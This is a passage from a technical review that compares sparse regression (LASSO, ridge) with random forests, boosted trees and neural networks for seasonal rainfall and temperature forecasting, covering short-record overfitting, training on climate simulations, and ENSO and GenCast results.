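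With observations from December to April, the elastic net in *Bound on forecasting skill for models of North Atlantic tropical cyclone counts* (2024) had a cross-validated error of 2.78 ± 0.12, against 2.81 ± 0.24 for an earlier model from 2012. In a second comparison, the earlier model had a slightly lower error, 2.46 ± 0.10 against 2.51 ± 0.14. The elastic net used only ocean temperatures, and many combinations of its two penalties worked about equally well. The comparison does not include LASSO, but it suggests that a penalised regression on a whole map can recover roughly the same information as a few predictors chosen by experts, without adding much to it.

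### Averaging a thousand LASSO models

Another way to go beyond a single LASSO regression is to fit many and average their forecasts. In *Statistical learning methods as a basis for skillful seasonal temperature forecasts*, Kämäräinen, Uotila and colleagues did this for seasonal temperatures in Scandinavia, western Europe and a larger European region. Of their 31 candidate predictors, 25 were principal components of global ocean temperature from one to five seasons earlier, and six described the circulation high in the atmosphere. They fitted each of the 1,000 LASSO models to a random half of the years from 1915 to 1985, choosing from ten random predictors.

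In the test years, 1986–2010, the average forecast had a mean correlation of 0.51 with the observed temperatures across all regions and seasons. The single model with the best correlation in the training period reached 0.34.

Averaging linear regressions produces another linear regression, whose coefficients are the averages of the originals. Each predictor was available to about a third of the models, so a coefficient of 0.30 in all of those becomes about 0.10 in the average. The result has many small coefficients and few zeros, which makes it more like ridge than LASSO. (The researchers also stretched each model's forecasts to match the observed variability, so the final forecast is not exactly linear.)

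The gap between 0.51 and 0.34 probably exaggerates the benefit of averaging. The single model was fitted to only half the years and a third of the predictors, and picking the best of 1,000 models by their fit to the training period favours overfitted ones. A single LASSO regression on all the training years and all 31 predictors would have been a more informative comparison.

Much of the skill also came from slow changes in temperature. When Kämäräinen and colleagues removed the linear trends from the forecasts and observations in the test period, the ensemble's mean correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.36.

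They kept the test years out of the fitting and the selection of predictors, but calculated the principal components, seasonal averages and long-term trends from the whole 1915–2010 period. They also left out the Mediterranean and eastern Europe after finding those regions less predictable, so the average of 0.51 covers only the parts of Europe where the method worked best.

### Ridge after a network search

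In *Prediction and Predictability of the Wet-Season Rainfall over Southeast India*, Harini, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression to forecast October–December rainfall in Tamil Nadu ten months ahead. Most of the complexity is in how they chose the predictors. They divided the tropical oceans into 5,400 cells and, for each year, measured how strongly daily temperature changes in each cell were linked to later changes elsewhere. They kept the cells whose yearly influence correlated significantly with the following year's rainfall and rose and fell in phase with it, then removed cells that largely duplicated others.

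Harini and colleagues tested the forecasts on 1982–2024 in two ways, both of which left out the target year when fitting the regression. The correlation was 0.77 when they chose the predictors from all years, but 0.61 when they also left the target year out of the selection. The share of variance explained fell from 59% to 37%. They are clear about the difference and present only the lower figure as forecast skill.

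Unlike the Horn of Africa forecasts by Deman and colleagues, these forecasts kept substantial skill after the correction. The test was still not completely independent, because the researchers chose the strength of the ridge penalty to maximise the 0.77 figure, which relied on every year. They also trained on years after each target year.

The study did not compare ridge with LASSO, so it cannot show whether ridge was the better penalty. The search had already removed most of the irrelevant and overlapping predictors before the ridge fit, which is much of what LASSO would otherwise have done.

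The reported mean square error skill score is only 0.21, partly because the researchers scaled the forecasts to vary as much as the observed rainfall. At a correlation of 0.61, such forecasts can score at most 2 × 0.61 − 1 = 0.22. Forecasts with 0.61 times the observed variability would have scored 0.37.

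## Random forests and neural networks against sparse regression

Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can find curves and interactions between predictors without needing a separate input column for each, but in a short record they can also find many that are not real.

### How the learners fit data

A regression tree splits the training years into groups, for example by whether July's Niño 3.4 was above +0.5 °C. It uses the predictor and threshold that reduce the squared error most, then splits each group again in the same way. Its forecast for a new year is the average rainfall of the training years in the matching group. Because the second split can differ between groups, a tree can represent a dipole that affects rainfall only when the Pacific is near normal. But three even splits of 35 years leave groups of about four, and the average of four years has a standard error of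 half the year-to-year standard deviation.

A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree fits a random sample of years, drawn with replacement, so a 35-year record gives each tree about 22 different years. Each split can use only a random subset of the predictors. Averaging cancels much of the individual trees' error, and requiring a minimum number of years per group stops the trees from splitting the record too finely. Forests also need little tuning, which suits a short record.

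A forest's forecast is a weighted average of past rainfall totals, so it can never be wetter than the wettest training year. Unlike LASSO, a forest does not return to climatology when the predictors are useless. If its weights then amount to averaging ten of the 35 training years, picked roughly at random, its expected squared error is 1.10 times the rainfall variance. The error for climatology is 1.03 times the variance, so the forest has a skill of −0.07.

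Boosting builds trees, usually shallow ones, in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and the model adds only a small fraction of the new tree's forecast. With enough trees, the model will fit the training years almost perfectly, so the forecaster limits the number of trees, their depth and the fraction added. XGBoost is a popular program for boosting trees.

A neural network with one hidden layer computes several weighted sums of the predictors, applies a nonlinear function to each, and takes a weighted sum of the results. With six indices and five hidden units it has 6 × 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 41 coefficients, compared with seven for a linear regression. Training starts from random coefficients and changes them in small steps to reduce the error. Forecasters regularise networks by penalising the coefficients and by averaging networks with different random starts. They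 also stop training when the error in separate validation years stops falling, which leaves fewer years for fitting.

### Two indices in 35 years

The main reason to use random forests or neural networks is that the effect of one climate index may depend on another. To detect such an interaction, a forecaster needs years in which both indices were well away from normal. If two indices are unrelated, both are in their upper third in about one year out of nine, or about four years in a 35-year record. Indices that tend to rise and fall together are at opposite extremes even less often.

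| Years with both indices in an extreme third | 35 years, unrelated | 35 years, correlation 0.5 | 100 years, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3.9 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Both low | 3.9 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| First high, second low | 3.9 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| First low, second high | 3.9 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The simplest measure of an interaction is the effect of one index on rainfall when the other is high, minus its effect when the other is low. This difference combines four averages of about four years each, so its standard error is about one standard deviation of rainfall. If the two indices have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to about 1.2 standard deviations.

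For comparison, the whole effect of Niño 3.4 on rainfall at Lusaka, between typical years in the index's lowest and highest thirds, is about 1.1 standard deviations. Even if a second index switched that effect on and off completely, the interaction would be only about as large as its standard error.

A regression with a product column (one index times the other) does better because it also uses the moderate years. But if the product explains 5% of the rainfall variance, the forecaster still needs about 150 years for an 80% chance of a significant result. The forecaster must also pick the pair in advance from the 91 possible pairs of 14 indices. A curved response to a single index is easier to find, since each third of the record still has about 12 years.

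### A forest ahead on South Asian rainfall

Forecasters can get more rows by pooling many places. Krakauer (2019), in *Year-ahead predictability of South Asian Summer Monsoon precipitation*, did this and found an advantage for a random forest. The predictand was June–September rainfall in 2,215 half-degree cells, and the predictors were the strengths of about 40 patterns of global sea surface temperature in a single month. Krakauer trained the forest and a group LASSO on 1901–1996, tested them on 1997–2017, and repeated this for leads from 0 to 48 months. (A lead of 0 uses June temperatures, so the first month of the season is over before anyone could issue the forecast.)

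On average over leads of 0 to 17 months, the forest's root mean square error was 1.9% lower than climatology's, while group LASSO's was 1.2% lower. These correspond to mean square error skill scores of roughly 0.038 and 0.024. The forest also did better on probability forecasts at leads of up to 11 months.

However, the random forest's skill varied more than LASSO's between years and between neighbouring leads. The forest beat LASSO in the areas where LASSO had skill, but tended to be further below climatology where LASSO had little or no skill. At some leads, cross-validation set all of LASSO's coefficients to zero, so its forecast was exactly climatology. The forest could not revert to climatology in this way, and at long leads its probability forecasts were on average worse than climatology.

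The two methods received different information. Krakauer fitted one forest to all the cells together and also gave it each cell's latitude, longitude and average rainfall, and the calendar year. This made about 213,000 rows, but they contained only 96 years of ocean temperatures. Each tree used a random fifth of the rows, which would include some from every year. The trees therefore shared the same chance patterns from those 96 years, which averaging the trees could not remove.

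The forest's advantage may come partly from using the calendar year as a predictor. A tree that splits at 1970, for example, gives every test year the average of the last few training decades, which is a better baseline wherever rainfall has changed. Krakauer attributes the skill at lead times of several years to long-term climate change, which group LASSO could capture only through the warming of the ocean patterns. When Krakauer removed global warming from the ocean temperatures, the forest lost less skill than LASSO, as expected if it got the trend from the calendar year. Running the forest without the year, or LASSO with it, would have shown how much of the difference came from the method itself.

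Krakauer also tried ridge regression, but the penalty selected by cross-validation was usually so strong that the forecasts were just climatology. Ridge had done best in simulations with weak signals, but those simulations used an ideal penalty.

Krakauer does not conclude that nonlinear methods are generally better. The study used default values for most settings, and the linear method did better when there were fewer ocean patterns to choose from.

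### LASSO ahead in Korea and in simulated climates

In the 2025 follow-up to their work on spring rainfall, Lee and colleagues compared LASSO with a random forest for predicting seasonal rainfall totals in South Korea. LASSO with both pressure and ocean temperature predictors was the best model in every season.

The Korean study's correlation thresholds probably helped LASSO, because such screening favours predictors with a linear relationship to rainfall. In the Horn of Africa test by Deman and colleagues, the linear models no longer performed best once the test years were excluded from screening. The Korean result is therefore good evidence for LASSO only if that study also excluded its test years from screening.

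He, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Climate Variables with Weighted Lasso*, avoided this problem by giving every method the whole ocean map. They also had far more data because they used simulated climates. For each of three climate models, they estimated monthly land temperatures in Brazil, Peru and South-East Asia from the corresponding monthly temperatures at 5,881 ocean points. They trained on 100 years (1,200 months) at a time and tested on the following ten years.

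Their weighted LASSO penalises an ocean point more heavily the further it is from the land region. The table shows each method's root mean square error, averaged over the nine combinations of climate model and region. The units are standard deviations of the monthly temperature in the training years.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighted LASSO | 0.63 |
| LASSO | 0.65 |
| Neural network with a LASSO penalty | 0.69 |
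| Boosted trees | 0.71 |
| Neural network without a penalty | 0.81 |
| Neural network with a ridge penalty | 0.84 |
| Principal component regression | 0.93 |
| Neural network with both penalties | 1.20 |

The two LASSO versions did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the weighted one chose nearby ocean points more consistently.

He and colleagues attributed the networks' failure to overfitting. In the example they show, a network with eight hidden layers of 32 units fitted the training months better than the linear models did, but its error in the validation years was much higher. Its first layer has 5,881 × 32, or about 188,000, coefficients, which were estimated during tuning from only 80 years (960 months) of data.

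The main comparison was somewhat unfair to the neural networks because it used networks without a penalty. Adding a LASSO penalty to the network's coefficients closed about two-thirds of the gap to weighted LASSO. With a ridge penalty, a network had the lowest error in one of the nine cases. The very poor result with both penalties probably reflects bad tuning, since setting either penalty to zero would have given a much better network.

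The test decades also overlapped, because each started five years after the previous one, so the ten results for each case are not independent. The models estimated land temperature from ocean temperature in the same month, which is not forecasting. Still, the networks overfitted even with 1,200 months of data, which is 34 times as many rows as a 35-year seasonal record has.

### Recent work on short records

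*Winter Forecasting of September/October Rainfall in the Murray-Darling Basin and Southeastern Australia* (Marčelja, 2026) used neural networks with very little data. One example has two predictors, the July values of Niño 3.4 and the Dipole Mode Index, and 19 years of data starting in 2001, with 13 years used for training and six for validation. If the two indices were unrelated, each combination of extremes would occur in one or two of the 13 training years.

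Marčelja argues that the true relationship is curved, so a linear regression cannot represent it. Thirteen years are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Marčelja also expects linear regression to beat the networks whenever a few indices are not enough to describe the state of the oceans.

The study's best evidence is the forecasts that Marčelja placed in public archives before the springs of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 forecast from July data was for 29 mm less rain than average in the Murray–Darling Basin, and the actual shortfall was 29 mm. For Victoria, the forecast was 55 mm below average and the outcome was 39 mm below. For southeastern Australia as a whole, the forecast was 44 mm below average and the outcome was 32 mm below. Major forecasting agencies had expected a wet spring.

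This is a much cleaner test than a hindcast. But the three regions overlap, so it provides only about two independent cases, and guessing would get the direction right in both years a quarter of the time. A linear regression on the same indices might also have forecast a dry spring in 2025.

*Exploring Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Explainable AI Methods for Seasonal Precipitation* (Domingos, de Santiago Júnior and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores for South America. Its random forests, boosted trees and neural networks had an R² of 0.83 to 0.93 in every season of 2019, the only test year. But the R² was calculated across grid cells, so a model scores well just by forecasting more rain in the Amazon than in the Atacama Desert.

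Their summer scores imply a variance of about 8.5 (mm/day)² between cells, so a map of long-term average rainfall with a typical error of 1.1 mm a day would match their best network. They tested neither such a map nor a linear model. Their only outside benchmark was a Brazilian dynamical model, which did far worse. The best learner was a network in summer and XGBoost in winter, but a single year is too short to show whether such differences are real.

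Including climatology as a baseline can change the conclusion of a model comparison. In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly rainfall totals one month ahead at 35 stations in Bangladesh, training on 1950–1999 and testing on 2005–2013. Climatology had a mean absolute error of 80 mm, compared with 83 mm for ridge regression, 85 mm for a random forest and 90 mm for boosted trees. Ridge regression and the random forest were significantly worse than climatology in a test on the 32 stations with long enough records.

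The predictors were past rainfall and each station's climatology, with no ocean indices, so they gave the learners little information. The comparison therefore did not test whether a forest can make good use of El Niño, but it does show that more flexible learners can perform worse when the signal is weak.

Alve and colleagues also show how an unfair test can favour a random forest. They gave a forest only the station and the date, and split station-months at random into training and test sets. The forest's error was 77 mm, compared with 84 mm for climatology, because the training set included rainfall at other stations in the same months. When they tested it on later years instead, its error was 87 mm, compared with 80 mm for climatology.

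Using the calendar year as a predictor may have helped Krakauer's forest, but it made forecasts worse in Bangladesh. Removing the year and the station code from next-day rain forecasts there raised the Brier skill score of boosted trees from 0.074 to 0.091. Logistic regression separated wet days from dry ones almost as well as the best tree models, even with more than 600,000 station-days of data. More data did not give the complex models much of an advantage, probably because past rainfall contains little information beyond what a simple model can use.

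Studies labelled "machine learning" sometimes use linear models. Bobocea and Atchade (2025), in *Predicting Dry Spells of the West African Monsoon Season Using Machine Learning*, used logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the coefficients of neighbouring cells similar. The model was right 72% of the time, while always forecasting "no dry spell" would have been right 76% of the time. It had some ability to rank cases by risk, with an AUC of 0.65. However, they chose ocean regions partly by correlations over all the observed years, including the test years, which may have inflated the AUC. Their forecasts of the start of the rains missed by 11.5 days on average, compared with 11.8 days for always forecasting the average date.

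Their forecasts of how much of the region would have a dry spell look much better, with an average error of 6.7 percentage points against 17 for the mean, but this may be because of the baseline. They had added simulated years to the record, and dry spells were so common in those years that the average rose from 24% to 39%. If they used the combined average as their baseline, it was about 15 points too high for the observed years.

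Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Small Data for Big Tasks in Seasonal Weather Forecasting*, propose a compromise between a random forest and LASSO. Their method, NARMAX, usually starts with a large pool of candidate terms, including lagged values, squares and products of the predictors, and keeps only a few. The final model can be nonlinear and still sparse enough to interpret. They report that it forecasts as well as or better than other machine-learning methods when data are scarce, but their conference abstract includes no scores.

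Searching many candidate terms can produce false skill even when the final equation is short. With 14 indices at three lags each, there are 42 linear terms and 903 squares and products to search, so a fair test has to repeat the whole search without the test years.

### Weeks instead of seasons

Subseasonal forecasts, which look two weeks to two months ahead, have many more training cases than seasonal forecasts because each year provides dozens of weeks. They are a poor guide to how well a model can learn from one case a year, but they show whether complex models outperform sparse regression when the sample is larger.

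In *Assessment of machine learning-based approaches to improve sub-seasonal to seasonal forecasting*, Faye, de Andrade and colleagues predicted weekly rainfall departures in Senegal for June to September over 1982–2019, roughly 650 separate weeks. Ridge regression was best at every lead time, followed by ordinary linear regression. A random forest, boosted trees, a support vector machine and a neural network all did worse.

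However, the predictors favoured the linear models. For each atmospheric or ocean field, Faye and colleagues summed the values at the map points that correlated significantly with the rainfall, weighting each by its covariance with the rainfall, so each predictor was already a rough linear forecast. They also calculated the correlations from all years before cross-validating, so every model's scores are probably too high.

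Boosted trees did best of the ten methods that He, Li and colleagues compared in *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecasting via Machine Learning*. They forecast average temperatures 15 to 28 days ahead at 197 points across the United States, training on 30 years of daily data and testing on 105 dates in 2017 and 2018. They scored the forecasts by cosine similarity, which, like correlation, runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall size of the forecast departures. The table shows seven of the methods. "Nearby months" means that the training data came only from months close to the target date in the calendar.

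| Method | Mean score, all months | Mean score, nearby months |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| LASSO | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Regression on Niño and North Atlantic indices | 0.24 | – |
| Regression on recent temperature | 0.20 | – |
| Convolutional network | 0.17 | – |
| Basic neural network | 0.08 | – |

The recurrent network, which reads the data in time order, reached second place only after several redesigns. XGBoost scored 0.05 higher than LASSO, but each score had a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. The test dates were a week apart and each forecast covered two weeks, so the forecasts were not independent. The regression on a few indices scored only 0.01 lower than LASSO, and its median score was higher (0.32 against 0.26). Most methods did no better than climatology on squared error.

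Restricting the training data to nearby months lowered scores by about a third for XGBoost and LASSO and by half for the recurrent network. The researchers suspect the smaller sample caused the drop. Even then, the models had several months of daily data from each year, whereas a seasonal forecaster has one case per year.

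## Training on climate simulations to escape the short record

Scheuerer and colleagues' forecasts for East Africa did not improve when they started the record in 1950, but climate simulations can provide thousands of extra years of data. Forecasters can fit a statistical model to simulated seasons and then use it to predict real ones.

### Borrowing years from a simulation

A 500-year climate simulation provides 500 winters of ocean temperatures and rainfall. If the simulated physics is right, the link between the two is the same as in the real world. The forecaster expresses the predictors and the predictand as departures from the simulation's own average, so a simulation that is always 1 °C too warm does not affect the fit. The forecaster then fits a regression, a random forest or a neural network to the simulated years, enters observed ocean temperatures into the fitted model, and compares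 its forecasts with the observed rainfall.

Training on climate simulations can raise the sample size n from 35 to several thousand. It also leaves the whole observed record for testing, as long as the forecaster does not use it to choose the penalty or the best simulation. Stevens and colleagues took only the correlations between ocean boxes from simulations.

The drawback is that the statistical model also learns the simulation's mistakes. In the Lusaka example, with everything in standard deviations, the coefficient on Niño 3.4 is −0.49, and the index leaves 0.76 of the rainfall variance unexplained. Suppose that these are the true values and that a simulation gives a coefficient b instead. The expected squared error of the forecasts is then

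0.76 + (b + 0.49)²

If b is +0.49, the simulated teleconnection has the right strength but the wrong sign, and the error is 1.72, compared with 1 for climatology. A longer simulation would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong coefficient. Cross-validation within the simulated years would not reveal the problem, because the left-out years contain the same false teleconnection.

The accuracy a simulation needs depends on the number of coefficients. In ordinary regression, estimating one slope from 35 observed years adds about 0.76/32 = 0.024 to the error. A simulated coefficient does better only if it is within about 0.15 of the true one, here between −0.34 and −0.64. With 20 uncorrelated predictors that together explain the same share of the variance, estimating the slopes from observations adds 0.76 × 20/13 = 1.17, so even a poor simulation would do better. To beat climatology too,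 the squared errors of its 20 coefficients must add up to less than 0.24. A forecaster using one well-known index therefore has much less to gain from simulations than one using a whole ocean map.

### Summer temperature in Texas

DelSole and Banerjee tested the method by predicting average June–August temperature in and around Texas from Pacific sea surface temperatures. They fitted the same kinds of regression to 33 observed summers (1982–2014) and to simulated ones.

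They assumed that only broad ocean patterns matter, because fine ones are hard to observe and differ between simulations. They described each summer's Pacific by up to 50 patterns, starting with the basin-wide average, the east–west contrast and the north–south contrast, and continuing to finer detail. They then applied ridge or LASSO to the coefficients of these patterns. Fine patterns usually vary less from year to year than broad ones, so they need larger coefficients to affect the forecast equally, and the penalty suppresses them more. They also tried regression on EOFs, and unpenalised regression on the broadest few patterns.

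In tenfold cross-validation on the observed summers, no regression had significant skill at any penalty strength. Leave-one-out cross-validation had given skill scores of 0.9 or more, which would mean that the Pacific explained at least 90% of the variance in Texas summers. DelSole and Banerjee could not explain the disagreement, and they present it as a warning about fitting regressions to 33 or fewer years of data.

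The simulated summers came from hindcasts by 12 dynamical models. Most models had 33 years of hindcasts, and DelSole and Banerjee used six runs from each of five starting months (January to May), giving 33 × 5 × 6 = 990 cases per model. Pooling all the models gave more than 11,000 cases. These are not fully independent, since runs that began in the same month, such as the six from May 1997, started from nearly the same ocean conditions. Still, tenfold and leave-one-out cross-validation now gave similar results, and many of the regressions had significant skill at predicting left-out simulated summers.

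The more important test was on observed Texas summers, none of which had been used to estimate the regressions' coefficients. For most of the dynamical models, LASSO, ridge and EOF regressions trained on the model's simulations predicted these summers with significant skill at reasonable penalty strengths. For the other models, the correlations were positive but not significant. The regression trained on the pooled cases did about as well as the best of the individual regressions.

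DelSole and Banerjee then varied the number of simulated cases, drawing ten random samples of each size from the pool. With fewer than 50 cases, few regressions had significant skill on the observations. Negative correlations were still common with about 100 cases, and skill became reliably significant only above about 500.

The formula for slope errors gives similar numbers. With 100 independent cases, an unpenalised regression on 50 patterns has roughly twice the unavoidable error (1 + 50/48 = 2.04). The excess falls to 11% with 500 cases and 5% with 990. If the ocean explained 20% of the variance, then with 100 cases the regression would do much worse than climatology, and with 500 its skill would be about 0.11. The figure of 500 applies to a weak signal spread over many possible patterns. For a single index chosen in advance, with a correlation as strong as the one at Lusaka, about 30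 years of data give an 80% chance of a significant result.

This result used ocean temperatures from the same summer as the Texas temperatures, so it could not serve as a forecast. When DelSole and Banerjee used March–May ocean temperatures instead, only the regressions trained on two of the dynamical models had significant skill, and only for a narrow range of penalties. Those regressions had no significant skill at predicting summers simulated by the same models, so a forecaster would have had no reason to choose them.

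The dynamical models' forecasts from May had no skill for Texas either. To find out why, DelSole and Banerjee put each model's predicted summer ocean temperatures into the regression, which reproduced much of that model's Texas forecast. When they put in the observed ocean temperatures instead, the regression's forecasts usually became significantly skilful. The dynamical models evidently represented the teleconnection well enough but failed to predict the ocean temperatures.

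### Simulation-trained LASSO against one index

Buchmann and DelSole (2021), in *Week 3–4 Prediction of Wintertime CONUS Temperature Using Machine Learning Techniques*, forecast average temperature over days 14 to 28 for the United States without Alaska and Hawaii (CONUS). The forecasts started from every day in December, January and February. They used only the previous week's sea surface temperatures as predictors, which a forecaster would have had, and compared the results with a regression on Niño 3.4.

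The predictand was the strength of one broad temperature pattern, which accounts for 12.4% of the variance of two-week temperatures across the country. Buchmann and DelSole tried several such patterns and could predict only this one. It closely resembles the effect of El Niño, so Niño 3.4 was a strong competing predictor.

The training data were 18 simulations of at least 100 years each, about 2,900 years in total, with greenhouse gases and other outside influences held at 1850 levels. The test data were 37 observed winters between 1981 and 2018. The error measure is the forecasts' mean squared error divided by that of climatology, so 1 means no skill.

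The regression on Niño 3.4 had an error of 0.889. When trained on the observed winters, ridge and LASSO did worse and were not significantly better than climatology. Training on simulations helped both, but the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers represented the ocean.

| Ocean predictors, trained on simulations | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Broad-to-fine patterns, tropical Pacific | 0.864 | 0.871 |
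| The same patterns, weighted towards broad ones | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| EOFs, Atlantic and Pacific | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| EOFs, tropical Pacific | 0.894 | 0.936 |
| Broad-to-fine patterns, Atlantic and Pacific | 0.918 | 0.914 |

Four of these ten models did worse than Niño 3.4. The best one had about 3% less error than Niño 3.4, which probably overstates the improvement, because it was the best of ten on the same 37 winters. The researchers also used the observed winters to choose the penalty strength, although they left out each target year. In a random walk test, which counts how often one forecast comes closer than the other, the best models were significantly better than Niño 3.4 on only about 10% of starting dates. Buchmann and DelSole call the improvement modest.

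LASSO, trained on thousands of simulated years, selected only the first of the tropical Pacific EOFs. This EOF has a correlation of 0.98 with Niño 3.4, so it is roughly the index that forecasters already use.

Very different coefficient maps produced similar forecasts. Ridge produced smooth maps from the ocean grid and LASSO picked isolated points, yet most of the resulting forecasts had correlations above 0.9 with Niño 3.4. Buchmann and DelSole built an extreme example by combining the first EOF, with a coefficient of −1, and the hundredth, with a coefficient of 0.3. The map looks like random speckle, but its forecast has a correlation of 0.95 with Niño 3.4. The hundredth EOF dominates the map but hardly varies in the real ocean, so it contributes almost nothing to the forecast.

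LASSO models trained on the Russian simulation inmcm4 or the Japanese simulation MIROC-ESM could not beat climatology at any penalty strength, and ridge also failed with inmcm4. Earlier evaluations had found the sea surface temperatures and El Niño teleconnections of both simulations comparable to those of other climate models, so a forecaster could not easily have ruled them out beforehand. Pooling many simulations reduces the effect of one bad simulation but cannot remove errors that they all share.

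### Forests and networks with thousands of winters

Simulations should help nonlinear models even more. Two unrelated indices are both in their upper third only about four times in 35 years, but about 380 times in 3,400 simulated years. The larger sample cuts the standard error of a simple interaction estimate from about one standard deviation of rainfall to about 0.1.

A 2021 study trained models to forecast winter precipitation in the western United States using 40 runs of a single climate model. Each run covered 1920–2005, giving about 3,400 simulated winters in total. The predictors were EOFs of ocean temperature, wind and other atmospheric fields, some taken from up to 12 months earlier. The forecasting models predicted which of four patterns each winter would follow: wet everywhere, dry everywhere, wet in the north and dry in the south, or the reverse.

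The team compared a random forest, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network with seven dynamical models over the observed winters since 1980. For November–January, three of the four machine-learning models chose the right pattern 40% to 50% of the time, and two of them did at least as well as every dynamical model. For January–March, the random forest and one of the neural networks were right more than half the time, although two of the dynamical models were competitive. All these scores were higher than the score from always choosing the most common pattern.

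These are good results for a difficult region, but with about 40 winters, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The learners also forecast the "wet everywhere" pattern poorly. It occurred in 17.5% of the January–March test seasons, but the forest predicted it in only 2.6%. In early 2016, after a major El Niño, every learner and every dynamical model forecast a wet south and a dry north, and the opposite happened.

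The team did not test a linear model on the same simulated winters, so the results do not show that modelling nonlinear relationships and interactions improved the forest's or the networks' predictions. The forest's most important predictor was the leading pattern of tropical Pacific temperature, which is essentially El Niño, so a regression on the Niño 3.4 index might have predicted the right pattern nearly as often.

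More recent networks forecast the whole globe. Palma, Peraza and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers*, trained one on CMIP6, a collection of simulations from climate centres around the world. The network takes six months of global maps of temperature, precipitation and air pressure patterns, and produces many possible forecasts for the season that begins a month later. A separate smooth curve predicts the warming trend, so predicting that trend does not count towards the network's skill.

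Palma and colleagues compared the network's forecasts for 2001–2021 with climatology and SEAS5. SEAS5 was better in most of the tropics and over most of the ocean. The network's temperature forecasts were better in parts of the United States, Europe, northwest Africa and southern South America, but its precipitation forecasts rarely improved on SEAS5. They point out that in places where SEAS5 has no skill, a network can beat it simply by staying close to climatology, so they count an improvement only where the network beats both. This leaves a much smaller area, which for temperature includes parts of the United States and northwest Africa.

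The network's precipitation forecasts had correlations between 0.5 and 0.7 in the Horn of Africa in September–November, which overlaps with the season when LASSO had skill in East Africa. The study has no regression baseline, so it is unclear whether the network learned more than the El Niño and dipole signals that a sparse model would use.

Forecasters can also search the simulations for situations that resemble the present and use what happened next as the forecast. *AI-informed model-analogs for understanding subseasonal-to-seasonal jet stream and North American temperature predictability* (2025) uses a neural network to identify which parts of the map must match. In a limited comparison with three operational dynamical models, this method was more skilful overall than two of them and less skilful than the third.

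### Forecasting El Niño itself

El Niño forecasts are the best-known success of simulation-trained networks. In 2019 Ham and colleagues trained a network on an earlier collection of simulations and then continued the training on reconstructions of the observed ocean, a two-stage procedure called transfer learning. According to *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025), the network beat the leading dynamical models at leads of more than six months, and its correlation with the observed Niño 3.4 stayed above 0.5 for up to 17 months. (ENSO, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, covers both El Niño and La Niña.)

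Later work leaves it less clear whether the simulations are necessary. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* uses only observations and reconstructions from the satellite era, and reports skill in forecasting, up to two years ahead, whether the Pacific will be in El Niño, La Niña or neither.

*Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without simulations. A diffusion model is a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible map remains. The version trained first on CMIP6 simulations had a correlation above 0.5 at leads of up to 26 months over 1980–2021, but its forecasts were much worse after 2000. Another version was trained only on a reconstruction of ocean temperatures for 1940–1999. Over 2000–2023, its correlation stayed above 0.5 at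 leads of up to 14 months, compared with seven months for the version trained first on simulations.

Xu and colleagues blame errors in the simulated El Niños, which the network had to unlearn. The test covers 24 years and only a handful of El Niño events, so the exact number of months is uncertain. Averaged over all leads up to 30 months, the simulation-trained version's error in Niño 3.4 was 0.66 °C. The index departs from normal by roughly 0.7 °C on average, so forecasting normal conditions every month would have been almost as accurate.

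Palma, Verjans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models*, examined the same problem using artificial data with known properties. They generated 120,000 months of ocean temperatures with a simple statistical model of the tropical Pacific, trained diffusion models on blocks of different lengths, and compared the resulting maps with held-out months. They tested whether the diffusion models reproduced the right kinds of variation, such as the tendency of El Niño to be stronger than La Niña in the eastern Pacific, but did not test forecasts.

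With 720 months of training data, the length of Xu's 60-year record, the network's map of this warm–cold imbalance had a median correlation of 0.83 with the true map. The map computed directly from the training months had a correlation of 0.84, so the network had learned almost everything they contained about the imbalance. But the network's correlation ranged from 0.65 to 0.94, depending on which 720 months were used. This range became narrow only with about 5,000 months of training data, or more than 400 years.

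Training first on CMIP6 simulations did not overcome this limit. A network trained only on data imitating those simulations scored 0.48. After further training on the 720 target months, it scored 0.83, the same as a network that had never used the simulations. Starting with simulations clearly helped only when the target record was much shorter. With 60 months, it raised the score from 0.32 to 0.50. Xu found instead that the simulations did lasting harm, but the two studies measured different things.

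Stronger regularisation did not help either. The researchers already ended training when the error on separate months stopped falling, and adding a ridge-like penalty and randomly switching off parts of the network during training lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.59. Regularisation can stop a network from fitting noise, but it cannot supply the kinds of El Niño missing from the record. When the researchers removed the most extreme months from the training data, the network did not produce such extremes.

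### AI weather models run for a season

Another way to get more cases is to train on weather instead of seasons. A network that predicts the atmosphere 12 hours ahead gets about 730 cases from every year of data. Forecasters can feed each prediction back in as the next starting point to extend the forecast months ahead. They hope the network has learned how the atmosphere responds to the ocean, even though the ocean has little effect over 12 hours.

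Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, tested this with Google DeepMind's GenCast, a weather model designed for forecasts of up to about two weeks. They started it on 1 November each year from 2004 to 2024 and ran it to the end of February. GenCast does not predict the ocean, so they held the ocean's departure from normal at its 1 November value. In a second set of runs, they supplied the observed ocean temperatures, which a forecaster could not have known on 1 November. The table gives the average correlations between the runs and observed December–February conditions, with the trend removed.

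| | GenCast, ocean departures fixed | GenCast, observed ocean | SEAS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Temperature, north of the tropics | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Temperature, south of the tropics | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Air pressure, tropics | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
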